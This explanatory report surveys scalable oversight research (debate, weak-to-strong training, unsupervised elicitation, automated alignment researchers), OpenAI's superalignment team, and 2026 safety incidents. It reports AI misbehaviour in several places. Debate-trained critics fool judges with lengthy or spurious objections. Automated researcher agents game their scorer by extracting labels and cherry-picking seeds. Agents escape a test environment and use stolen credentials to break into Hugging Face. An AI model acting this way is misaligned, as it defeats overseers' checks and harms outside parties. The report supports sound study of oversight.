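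Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many right answers as before. This is more useful than rejecting fewer right answers, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

A gap in ability between debater and judge was not enough for debate to help the judge. The gap is nearly the same in the third and fourth rows, but only the judge in the third row benefited. In the two pairings without a benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also checked the answers much less when there was a critic, and summarised its disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it.

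Removing the later rounds, in which the two sides answered each other, made no measurable difference. Most of the benefit came from one independent critique. This is awkward for supporters of debate, because repeated exchanges are supposed to narrow the dispute and so let debate go beyond an ordinary critic model. The study covers only five pairings, though, and the researchers didn't train any model on the verdicts.

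### When the gap widens

A method that works for a slightly weaker judge may fail for a much weaker one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, treats oversight as a contest between an overseer, the "Guard", and an opponent trying to get past it, the "Houdini". The researchers had models play four such games, gave them Elo ratings in each role, and measured how the ratings changed with general ability. In debate, more capable Guards did better while more capable Houdinis gained almost nothing. In a game about hiding malicious code, the reverse was true.

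They used these trends to calculate how often a chain of oversight would succeed. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. For a final model 400 Elo points above the first overseer, the chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% of the time in the other three games. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score ten times as many points as the opponent. The success rates fell as the gap grew. The figures apply to real oversight only to the extent that these four simplified games represent it.

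### Training with debate

Until recently, most experiments only tested whether debate helped a judge, and did not train the debaters to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training and could solve about two thirds of the problems itself.

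The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In the baseline, the judge saw the solution without criticism. The researchers used the right answers only to measure the results, except in a third version that trained directly on them.

The baseline model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward kept rising. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. This is the most encouraging result, because a developer without known answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

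The peak itself was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% for the baseline. Training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 45%

of the gap. With an even weaker judge, the model exploited its mistakes sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Later rounds may therefore be more valuable in training than they were in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

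Debate also gave the model a new way to cheat. In preliminary runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections, which persuaded the judge, and was soon winning on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They think critics trained by debate will probably exploit the judge by default, and they acknowledge that the limit can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle fault. A debate about a long research project would surely need more than 150 words. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

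### Use in released models

The closest thing to debate in the training of a released model comes from mathematics. Li and colleagues mention large-scale training in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. They cite 2025 work by Zhihong Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek, who built DeepSeekMath-V2, which anyone can download. Like debate, the method uses a second layer of criticism. But DeepSeek rewarded its critic for matching experts' grades and identifying real faults, while a debater is rewarded for beating an opponent, a contest that is supposed to make honesty the winning strategy.

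Other public evidence concerns research or plans. Google DeepMind's debate training was an experiment. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who led the first sandwiching experiment, describes an agenda for debates between AI systems with a human judge. A collaborator at Anthropic helped to write up the agenda. Irving thinks the leading companies all plan to rely on some version of scalable oversight. He also believes they have been training reasoning models on models' critiques of their own work since OpenAI's o1, but says he doesn't know for certain. Even if he is right, such training uses AI feedback but not necessarily debate. Bodkin and colleagues found no documented use in production either.

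### Why companies might not use them

The simplest explanation is that the methods don't work well enough yet. Irving told 80,000 Hours that current models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops, whereas people can debate for hours. Training with debate has produced a small gain on one kind of task, and only after careful adjustment.

Cost probably matters too. To keep debate training stable, the Google researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and they used only half of each batch to train the model to solve problems. Irving thinks the alignment methods that work may be slower and more expensive than those that don't, and gives a slowdown of 2 to 10 times as an example of what companies might accept only during a pause. But companies already pay a lot for expert-written rubrics, so a moderate extra cost probably wouldn't stop them from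 using debate if it clearly produced a better product.

Companies may also have had little need for debate so far. In the Google experiment, training on known answers worked better than debate, so a company that has the answers would do better to train on them. For much other work, it can hire experts. Little need and modest results together seem the most likely explanation for the lack of adoption. Better results won't necessarily change that, because researchers can most easily show that debate works on tasks with known answers, where companies have a better alternative. Debate could be worth far more on tasks where nobody knows the answer, but a company would find it hard to measure the benefit. Optimists rely on the pressure to adopt profitable methods, which is weak when companies can't tell whether a method is profitable.

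Finally, companies could be using these methods in secret. They disclose little about how they train their best models, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence that they don't use them. Google's case is slightly clearer, because in August 2026 its researchers presented their experiment as the first evidence that this kind of debate training reduces reward hacking. That would be odd if the company had long used it successfully in its main models. Other companies may have done more.

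### Whether they could ever work

Irving argued about the long-term prospects with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, at a conference in August 2026. *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records that they began by taking turns to state beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener raised his hand higher the more he disagreed. Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

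Irving is far from confident, however. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he says nobody can yet prove scalable oversight would work even in a simplified mathematical model of superintelligence. He compares training against a weak supervisor to training a Go program against a weak opponent, where the program learns tricks that beat that opponent but then loses badly to a strong one. He hopes oversight can correct itself, because a model that starts close enough to good behaviour might help supervise its successors in a way that keeps them good or makes them better. If alignment instead requires hitting a very precise target, Irving doesn't expect people to manage it.

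According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano also thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves as progress accelerates. People would then have to judge whether the AI's solution was right, which is the kind of problem these protocols were supposed to solve.

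Irving's new research organisation, Resolution, is working on several approaches at once because he doesn't know which will succeed. He thinks that superintelligence will most likely arrive within two or three years and that developers should already have slowed down to allow more time for this work.

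## Weak supervisors training stronger models

Debate and related methods are meant to improve the supervisor's judgments. Other researchers accept flawed judgments and study whether a strong model can still learn the right lesson from them. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when a strong model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. In Google's RLAIF study, by contrast, a large model labelled data for a small one.

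### OpenAI's experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had no superhuman model for people to supervise, so these members of OpenAI's superalignment effort put a small model in the place of people. Their models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. The experiment had three steps:

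1. They trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples.
2. They trained a large model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, an estimate of the best the large model can do.

The main measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (ceiling − weak score)

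Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right. The large model gets 72% after training on the small model's labels and 80% after training on correct labels. The PGR is then (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60%.

Burns and colleagues had a reason to expect a strong model to do more than imitate its weak supervisor. A model that can write complicated code probably has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. The supervisor then only has to show the model which part of its existing knowledge to use.

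On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a model of roughly GPT-2's ability supervised it. On chess puzzles, the PGR was near zero with the weakest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the two models were closer in ability. When the task was to predict which of two replies people would prefer, using the data that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the large model usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even when the models were fairly similar in size. In the example above, a PGR of 10% would raise the large model's score from 60% to 62%.

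This last task was the commercially relevant one. Jan Leike, a co-author, said in a 2024 talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that he didn't care much about the language tasks and that reward modelling had gone "not as well as we hoped". He took the result as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, because a model much smarter than its raters might show only a fraction of its ability. But he said that people could usually still tell a good chatbot reply from a bad one. A company whose raters could do this had little immediate need for the method.

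### Learning the supervisor's mistakes

With unlimited data, a model trained in this way should copy its supervisor perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this in reward modelling. When the gap between the models was large, the strong model's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping training at the peak would have helped, but finding the peak requires correct labels.

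They therefore tried rewarding the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when those contradicted the supervisor's labels. On the language tasks, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the student was small, it did slightly worse than ordinary training. The method relies on the student being right where its supervisor is wrong, which is a reasonable assumption for common-sense questions but a riskier one for questions about the model's own conduct.

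"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested a chain of supervision like the one David Krueger criticised, in which each model trains a somewhat larger one. Two intermediate models improved the results in chess, especially for the largest students. The chain helped only a little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling.

Extra training on predicting the text of the replies, without the raters' preferences, did help reward modelling, raising the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Burns and colleagues described all their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

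### Where the analogy with people breaks down

Burns and colleagues list several differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman models:

- Superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may find it easy to copy people's mistakes. The large models had no such practice at imitating small models, and the largest copied their supervisors' mistakes least.
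- The models had read human answers to questions much like the ones in the tests. Superhuman knowledge may never appear in any text, which could make it harder to draw out.
- Small models may make different kinds of mistakes from people.
- Nobody knows how developers will build superhuman models, or whether those models will generalise in the same way.

The first two probably made the results look too good. Burns and colleagues ran a small test of the second, in which AlexNet, an early image classifier, supervised a model that had learned from images without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so a student doesn't need prior exposure to the right answers to outperform its supervisor.

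They also left out the last step of RLHF, so they didn't test whether a model could exploit the errors of a reward model trained this way.

### Reward models on unfamiliar data

A more recent study, *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026), suggests that even good results in reward modelling may not carry over to data from other sources. Models with one to two billion parameters supervised students with eight billion, which were then tested on preference data from new sources. The broad subject, such as helpfulness, stayed the same, but the prompts, the style of the replies and the raters' instructions changed. Students that had clearly outperformed their supervisors on familiar data often lost much of that advantage, and sometimes did worse than their supervisors.

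The study also shows a weakness of PGR. One student had a PGR of 1,537.5% on familiar data, yet its transfer to another set of harmlessness comparisons was slightly negative. PGR divides by the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, so it becomes meaningless when the gap is tiny. If the supervisor scores 80.0%, the ceiling is 80.1% and the student scores 81.5%, the PGR is 1,500%.

Le and colleagues think that training on one source pulls the strong model towards features peculiar to that source. Penalising the model for moving too far from its original internal representations made the results more balanced, but one strong model still scored 2.6 points below its supervisor on an unfamiliar dataset.

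### Training without a supervisor

If the strong model already knows the answers, perhaps it doesn't need a supervisor at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training data by searching for a set of labels that fit together. They call the method internal coherence maximization, or ICM. It scores a set of labels D as

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D)

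where P(D) is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose the model has to label four claims about what is more harmless: lying than honesty, honesty than lying, cheating on software tests than writing correct code, and the reverse. Each pair must have one true claim and one false one. Calling honesty and correct code more harmless gives a high score because, to the model, these two judgments belong together.

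The search starts with about eight random labels, adds or changes one label at a time, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, so it doesn't get stuck early on.

Models trained on these labels did almost as well as models trained on correct ones at recognising common misconceptions (90.9% against 92.0%) and wrong solutions to school mathematics problems (77.0% against 78.1%). The researchers also chose a task that people do badly, guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote. People got about 60% right and the model about 80%, the same as when it was trained on correct labels. This is evidence that a model can outperform the people available to label its data, although the ability is odd and the model needed to have it already.

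The most commercially interesting test used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Before any other fine-tuning, the model used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies. The researchers trained one reward model on these labels and another on production-quality human labels, then used each reward model to train an assistant. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

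These assistants were experiments, and nothing in the paper indicates that Anthropic released either of them. A reward model based on Claude Opus 4 scored them, so the comparison shows only that they were equally good by that model's standards. The first announcement, *Unsupervised Elicitation*, had reported that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 beat its human-supervised counterpart, while the later result, on a stronger model, was a tie.

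ICM can't find a concept that the model doesn't already treat as important. When the researchers secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, ICM did no better than guessing which poems they preferred. ICM could remove much of the labelling, but the researchers say people would still have to check whether the model had understood the developer's principles as intended, perhaps with scalable oversight methods.

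Follow-up work found more limits. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues compared ICM with simpler unsupervised methods and with training on correct labels. Correct labels pulled ahead when there were about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, probably because the model was by then learning something new. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested related methods on data chosen to be difficult. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. The methods also did poorly at spotting malicious computer commands, and often did worse when the training data contained few or no examples of them. When political opinions were mixed in with mathematics, the methods gave confident verdicts on the opinions, and one marked every liberal opinion as correct.

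No method handled all of these problems reliably. Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training itself, but that training relies on similar rewards for confidence. They warn that such a failure could stay hidden until it did serious damage, because developers would use these methods where they have no correct answers to check the results against.

### Automated researchers on the weak-to-strong problem

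*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a 2026 Anthropic experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve PGR for a pair of small open models with half a billion and four billion parameters. The agents proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on chat preferences and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

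The 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some used this to extract the correct labels by changing one answer and seeing whether the PGR rose. Others trained with many random seeds and kept whichever result scored best by chance. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found and tested the methods on new subjects. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method worked on mathematics but made the results on code worse.

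The attempt to transfer an idea to a commercial model failed. The method estimates how often the weak supervisor is wrong on each kind of example, and combines this with the strong model's own opinion. Suppose the supervisor prefers answer B and is right 60% of the time on such examples, while the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better. The corrected probability for A is

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 61%

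so the strong model overrules the label. If its own estimate for A is only 52%, the result is 42% and the supervisor's label stands. Something like this happened when the researchers tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's preferences were too faint to correct many labels, and the gain was half a point, which could have been chance.

Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report gives its PGR as 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 was apparently never tried at that scale. The researchers also asked Sonnet 4 to choose without reasoning first. One failed trial doesn't show that the approach can't work on large models, but no trial on them has succeeded.

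### Success on failures that benchmarks can measure

A second Anthropic project, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had more success with a different kind of problem. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They closed 26% to 96% of the gap to a perfect score on the benchmarks, and the improvements carried over to larger models and to a benchmark the agents had never seen. The agents' best methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

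The researchers chose these failures because public benchmarks could measure whether a fix worked. They contrast these failures with "hard-to-supervise alignment tasks like scalable oversight", where a fallible person would have to judge the agent's work and might miss its errors. The results are therefore good evidence that agents can improve an existing safety score, but weak evidence that they can solve the problem of supervising work nobody can score.

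Anthropic says the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but instruction-following scores fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The test for lost capabilities was too imprecise to reject a method unless a score fell by about 11 to 13 points.

In the test closest to production, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After Sonnet had spent 60 hours improving the data against an automated audit of behaviour, the early version scored 65% on that audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The comparison favours Sonnet, because the same audit was used to improve the data and to score the result. Sonnet could also use the audit results to see which data worked, whereas the strong model in Burns's 2023 experiment had only its supervisor's labels to learn from.

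Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, expects this kind of experimental work to be automated well before conceptual work, such as deciding what to measure, because conceptual progress has no comparable score. Optimizing very efficiently for a poor measure of alignment could even produce worse systems than following researchers' best guesses.

### Whether companies use it

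No public evidence shows that a company has used weak-to-strong training or unsupervised elicitation to produce a released model. The released Opus 4.8 went through Anthropic's full alignment training, and Sonnet 5's version was an experiment. Companies could be using such methods without disclosing it, but the published trials give them little reason to use them. Burns and colleagues had hoped that progress on weak-to-strong training would make current models easier to align, even before superhuman models exist. The two trials closest to that goal, on ChatGPT's preference data and on Claude Sonnet 4, produced small gains.

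Unsupervised elicitation has a better commercial case, since it matched expensive human labels on average. A company might well adopt it to save money on ordinary chat, where people can check a sample of the results. For work that people can't check, the company would first need to know that the model had found the right concept. The experiments established this by comparing the model's labels with correct ones, which the company wouldn't have for such work.

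## OpenAI's superalignment team and the demand for beyond-human oversight

The first weak-to-strong experiment came from a team that OpenAI had set up to learn how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company closed the team after ten months. The closure may have had little to do with the research, because one of the team's two leaders had voted to fire the company's chief executive. That possibility weakens the closure as evidence for critics who argue that AI companies won't pay for beyond-human oversight.

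### The promise of July 2023

OpenAI announced the team in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company admitted that RLHF relies on people's ability to supervise AI, and that its alignment methods would therefore not scale to superintelligence. It wanted to solve the core technical problems within four years, which means by July 2027, and promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date". (Compute is computing power, mostly on specialised chips.)

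The team planned to build an AI researcher roughly as good as a human one, then use large amounts of compute to have it do the rest of the work of aligning a superintelligence. To train this researcher, the team would work on scalable oversight and on how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to those they can't. It would test the whole process on models it had deliberately misaligned.

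OpenAI added that a solution would have to include evidence that convinced other researchers. Leopold Aschenbrenner contributed to the announcement. Earlier that year, he had forecast that unsolved alignment would stop companies from deploying their systems.

OpenAI said very clearly that it wanted beyond-human oversight. But making an announcement is much cheaper than providing the promised compute, so the budget is a better measure of what OpenAI wanted.

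### Whether the compute arrived

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and would reassign them. Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". According to Fortune (2024), he also said he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about its core priorities. The Decoder reports that he wanted OpenAI to put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models.

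A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited six people familiar with the team who said it never got close to the promised amount. It received a much smaller share in the company's quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more. One said the shortage had held back the team's more ambitious ideas. All six spoke anonymously, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike's public complaint supports their account.

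It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because nobody had defined it. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the final year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and therefore owed the effort 20. The team should have received about 4.3 units before it closed if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years, but less than one by then if OpenAI planned to provide only one unit in the first year.

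Under the second reading, the small budget would be excusable, but the team no longer existed when the larger allocations were due. OpenAI could still have used the compute for alignment work on other teams, many of which it had expected to contribute. No public accounts show whether it did. The promise would also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's total supply had since tripled, 20% of the old amount would be less than 7% of the new one.

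Former employees testified about this period when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial in spring 2026. Sutskever said the team had been doing the company's most important work "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He owned about $7 billion of OpenAI shares at the time, so he had no obvious financial reason to criticise the company. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on a different safety team and testified for Musk's side, said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Neither article mentions testimony about the compute promise. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial produced no verdict on the merits.

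### Other reasons for the team's end

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever, a board member, had voted to fire him and delivered the news. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Kahn's sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to win compute for it. Five of the sources said the compute shortage got worse after the crisis.

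Another source disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the start. If that is right, executives were turning down its requests while Sutskever was still one of the most powerful people in the company, and the crisis can't be the main explanation.

The conflict between Sutskever and Altman was also older than the team. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He therefore began considering it in November 2022 or earlier, at least seven months before the team launched, so the team depended from the start on a leader who was considering removing his boss. In an earlier deposition, quoted by CTech, Sutskever gave a more positive reason for leaving, "a big new vision" that suited a new company better.

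OpenAI said the work would continue within its broader research arm, where it had moved the researchers. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this possibility seriously but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Researchers who work alongside the people training the main models have a better chance of getting their ideas adopted than a separate team does.

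Some work did survive in this way. Maja Trębacz moved from working on CriticGPT to working on OpenAI's code reviewer, and deliberative alignment became part of the training of OpenAI's reasoning models. Both help with work that people can mostly judge. This fits the reply to Leike from Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who wanted "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a shift towards testing the models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones.

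Finally, chips were scarce, and OpenAI may have been refusing requests for them from all its teams. To find out whether it treated superalignment worse than other teams, we would need to compare the share of requests it refused from each team.

The closure is weak evidence about demand, since a company might close any team after its leader had tried to oust the chief executive. The team's small computing budget is better evidence. OpenAI had called this research critical to its mission, yet the team apparently needed a co-founder's influence to get the chips for it. The team that trained the next version of ChatGPT presumably didn't need such help, because everyone could see what the company would gain from its work.

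This evidence comes from one company over less than a year, when its best models were far weaker than today's. It shows that a public commitment to beyond-human oversight can mean little when it competes with products, but not how much companies would spend on such oversight once they needed it to release a product.

### Where the people and the research went

Leike joined Anthropic later in May 2024 to lead a team with much the same agenda of scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and automated alignment research. OpenAI lost many of its other alignment researchers that summer. Fortune (2024) lists Collin Burns, who led the weak-to-strong experiment, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who led the work on prover–verifier games, and John Schulman, who had taken over alignment research from Leike. Kirchner is now at Anthropic, where he helped run the 2026 experiment in which AI agents reduced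 misbehaviour in other models. That experiment comes fairly close to the automated researcher OpenAI had promised in 2023.

Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a secretive company that had raised more than $3 billion by late 2025 and was valued at $32 billion, according to CTech. Investors may have been betting on the company to build superintelligence rather than on its safety work. The company has not published enough for outsiders to tell how much of its work is on oversight.

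In late 2024, OpenAI dissolved Campbell's team, which had studied the risks of AGI and how to prepare for them. It had created a Mission Alignment team that September, mainly to help staff and the public understand the company's mission. Despite its name, this team was not a successor to superalignment, and OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026. OpenAI's technical alignment researchers carried on separately and published the work on code review.

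Much of the theoretical research moved outside the companies. Geoffrey Irving became chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Its alignment team studied debate and sketched how it might support an argument that a system is safe. In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including about £5.6 million from OpenAI. Irving has since founded Resolution, a non-profit that some reports call Sequent Research.

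These sums are small for the industry. The whole fund is worth about $36 million, which the data company Mercor took in roughly every 11 days in the first half of 2026. The comparison leaves out the undisclosed amounts that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI spend on their own research. OpenAI's contribution suggests that it saw some value in the work but was content to let others do it. Companies commonly take this attitude to basic research, because they usually can't stop competitors from using a theorem they paid for.

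### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a large group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because they needed information for a task. On August 18 the company announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also tightened its controls. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes automated monitors that track a model's reasoning, tool use and signs of trouble in its internal activity. If staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they must stop the process that set it off. eWeek calls the resulting cost substantial.

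A month later, a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the changes that followed, including safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Nuclear power and aviation have long used them. OpenAI now also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

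Then in November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest models could be safely released. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI responded that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

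Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is a lot for an article of this kind, but the companies employ thousands of people and the worried ones had more reason to talk. The article is good evidence of a serious internal debate but weaker evidence of what most employees believe. It also doesn't let outsiders check the tests.

### The October dismissals

Between the second pause and the Axios article, it became public that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, but gave few details.

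The researchers dispute this. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

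The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A company can have good reasons to restrict information about an unreleased model, and it could also use such a rule against employees whose work has become inconvenient. OpenAI's detailed findings might help, as would an account from METR of what it received and what it was allowed to see.

The researchers urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside monitors in. They also feared that the way the company had communicated about their dismissals would make colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If employees do become more cautious, the new safety cases will be less reliable, because reviewers need to hear about weaknesses from the people who know the system best. This could happen even if OpenAI was justified in firing all three.

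### Whether alignment has begun to limit deployment

The events of 2026 support part of Aschenbrenner's forecast. Employees are objecting, and both companies say safety could slow them down. But the two pauses lasted less than four weeks in total and interrupted training rather than sales. Companies also normally hold back their newest models for a while to test them or make them cheaper to run. The forecast would have better support if a company held back a finished model it could have sold, for many months, because it couldn't show that the model was safe.

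Even that might not create demand for scalable oversight. A company may refuse to release a model because criminals could use it to attack computer systems, and a perfectly obedient model would pose the same risk. That company needs safeguards against misuse, or customers it can trust. Oversight research becomes valuable when the company can't tell whether the model is trustworthy. The Axios article suggests that the companies face this problem too, since their models have been hard to control in tests.

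Recognizing the incidents so far also hasn't required beyond-human judgment. Anyone who sees an AI agent use stolen credentials can tell that something is wrong. But this is hard to notice in time when many agents are working faster than people can read. That calls for supervision that takes less human labor, which AI feedback already provides reasonably well.

OpenAI has responded by relying heavily on containment, which limits what a model can do if it misbehaves. Oversight, by contrast, is supposed to determine whether the model's work and conduct are good. The table lists what people still have to judge under each of the company's main measures.

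| Measure | Main purpose | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| No live internet access during frontier training | Containment | Whether the barrier holds |
| A central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds | Containment | When to use it |
| Strong models that keep testing the barriers | Containment, with AI help | Whether they report every weakness they find |
| Automated monitoring of reasoning and tool use | Oversight, with AI help | Whether an alarm is false |
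| Safety cases and reviews | Either, depending on the argument | Whether the argument is sound |

It makes sense to start with containment, because engineers can build it in weeks without solving a research problem that has been open since 2016. A safety case can also rest entirely on containment, by arguing that a model couldn't do serious harm even if it tried. But that argument is harder to make for a product, since customers want an agent that can use the internet, spend money and work inside their systems.

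Two of the new measures could increase demand for better oversight, though. One is the rule about alarms. Suppose the monitors raise 20 alarms a week during a training run, and staff can show in time that 90% of them are false. The run then stops twice a week. If a better method lets staff clear 99%, the run stops only once every five weeks, and the company can calculate how much money it has saved. Companies considering debate and similar methods have had no such estimate of what being unable to judge costs them. But the rule also rewards any method that quickly makes staff confident, whether or not they are right, and AI explanations had that effect in Recchia and colleagues' study.

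The other is the requirement for safety cases. If a model becomes too capable for OpenAI to argue convincingly that it can be contained, OpenAI will have to argue that the model wouldn't cause harm even when it could. It would then need evidence about how the model behaves in situations that people can't fully assess, which the superalignment team was supposed to provide. No public document shows that any company has yet released a model based on such an argument.

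According to Mills, employees are also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would reduce the risk from customers and criminals, but as Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. The company's researchers would use it for some of the hardest and most consequential work, including designing its successors. Containment could stop the model from copying itself to another server, but it wouldn't help the researchers decide whether to trust a training plan that the model had written and none of them fully understood.
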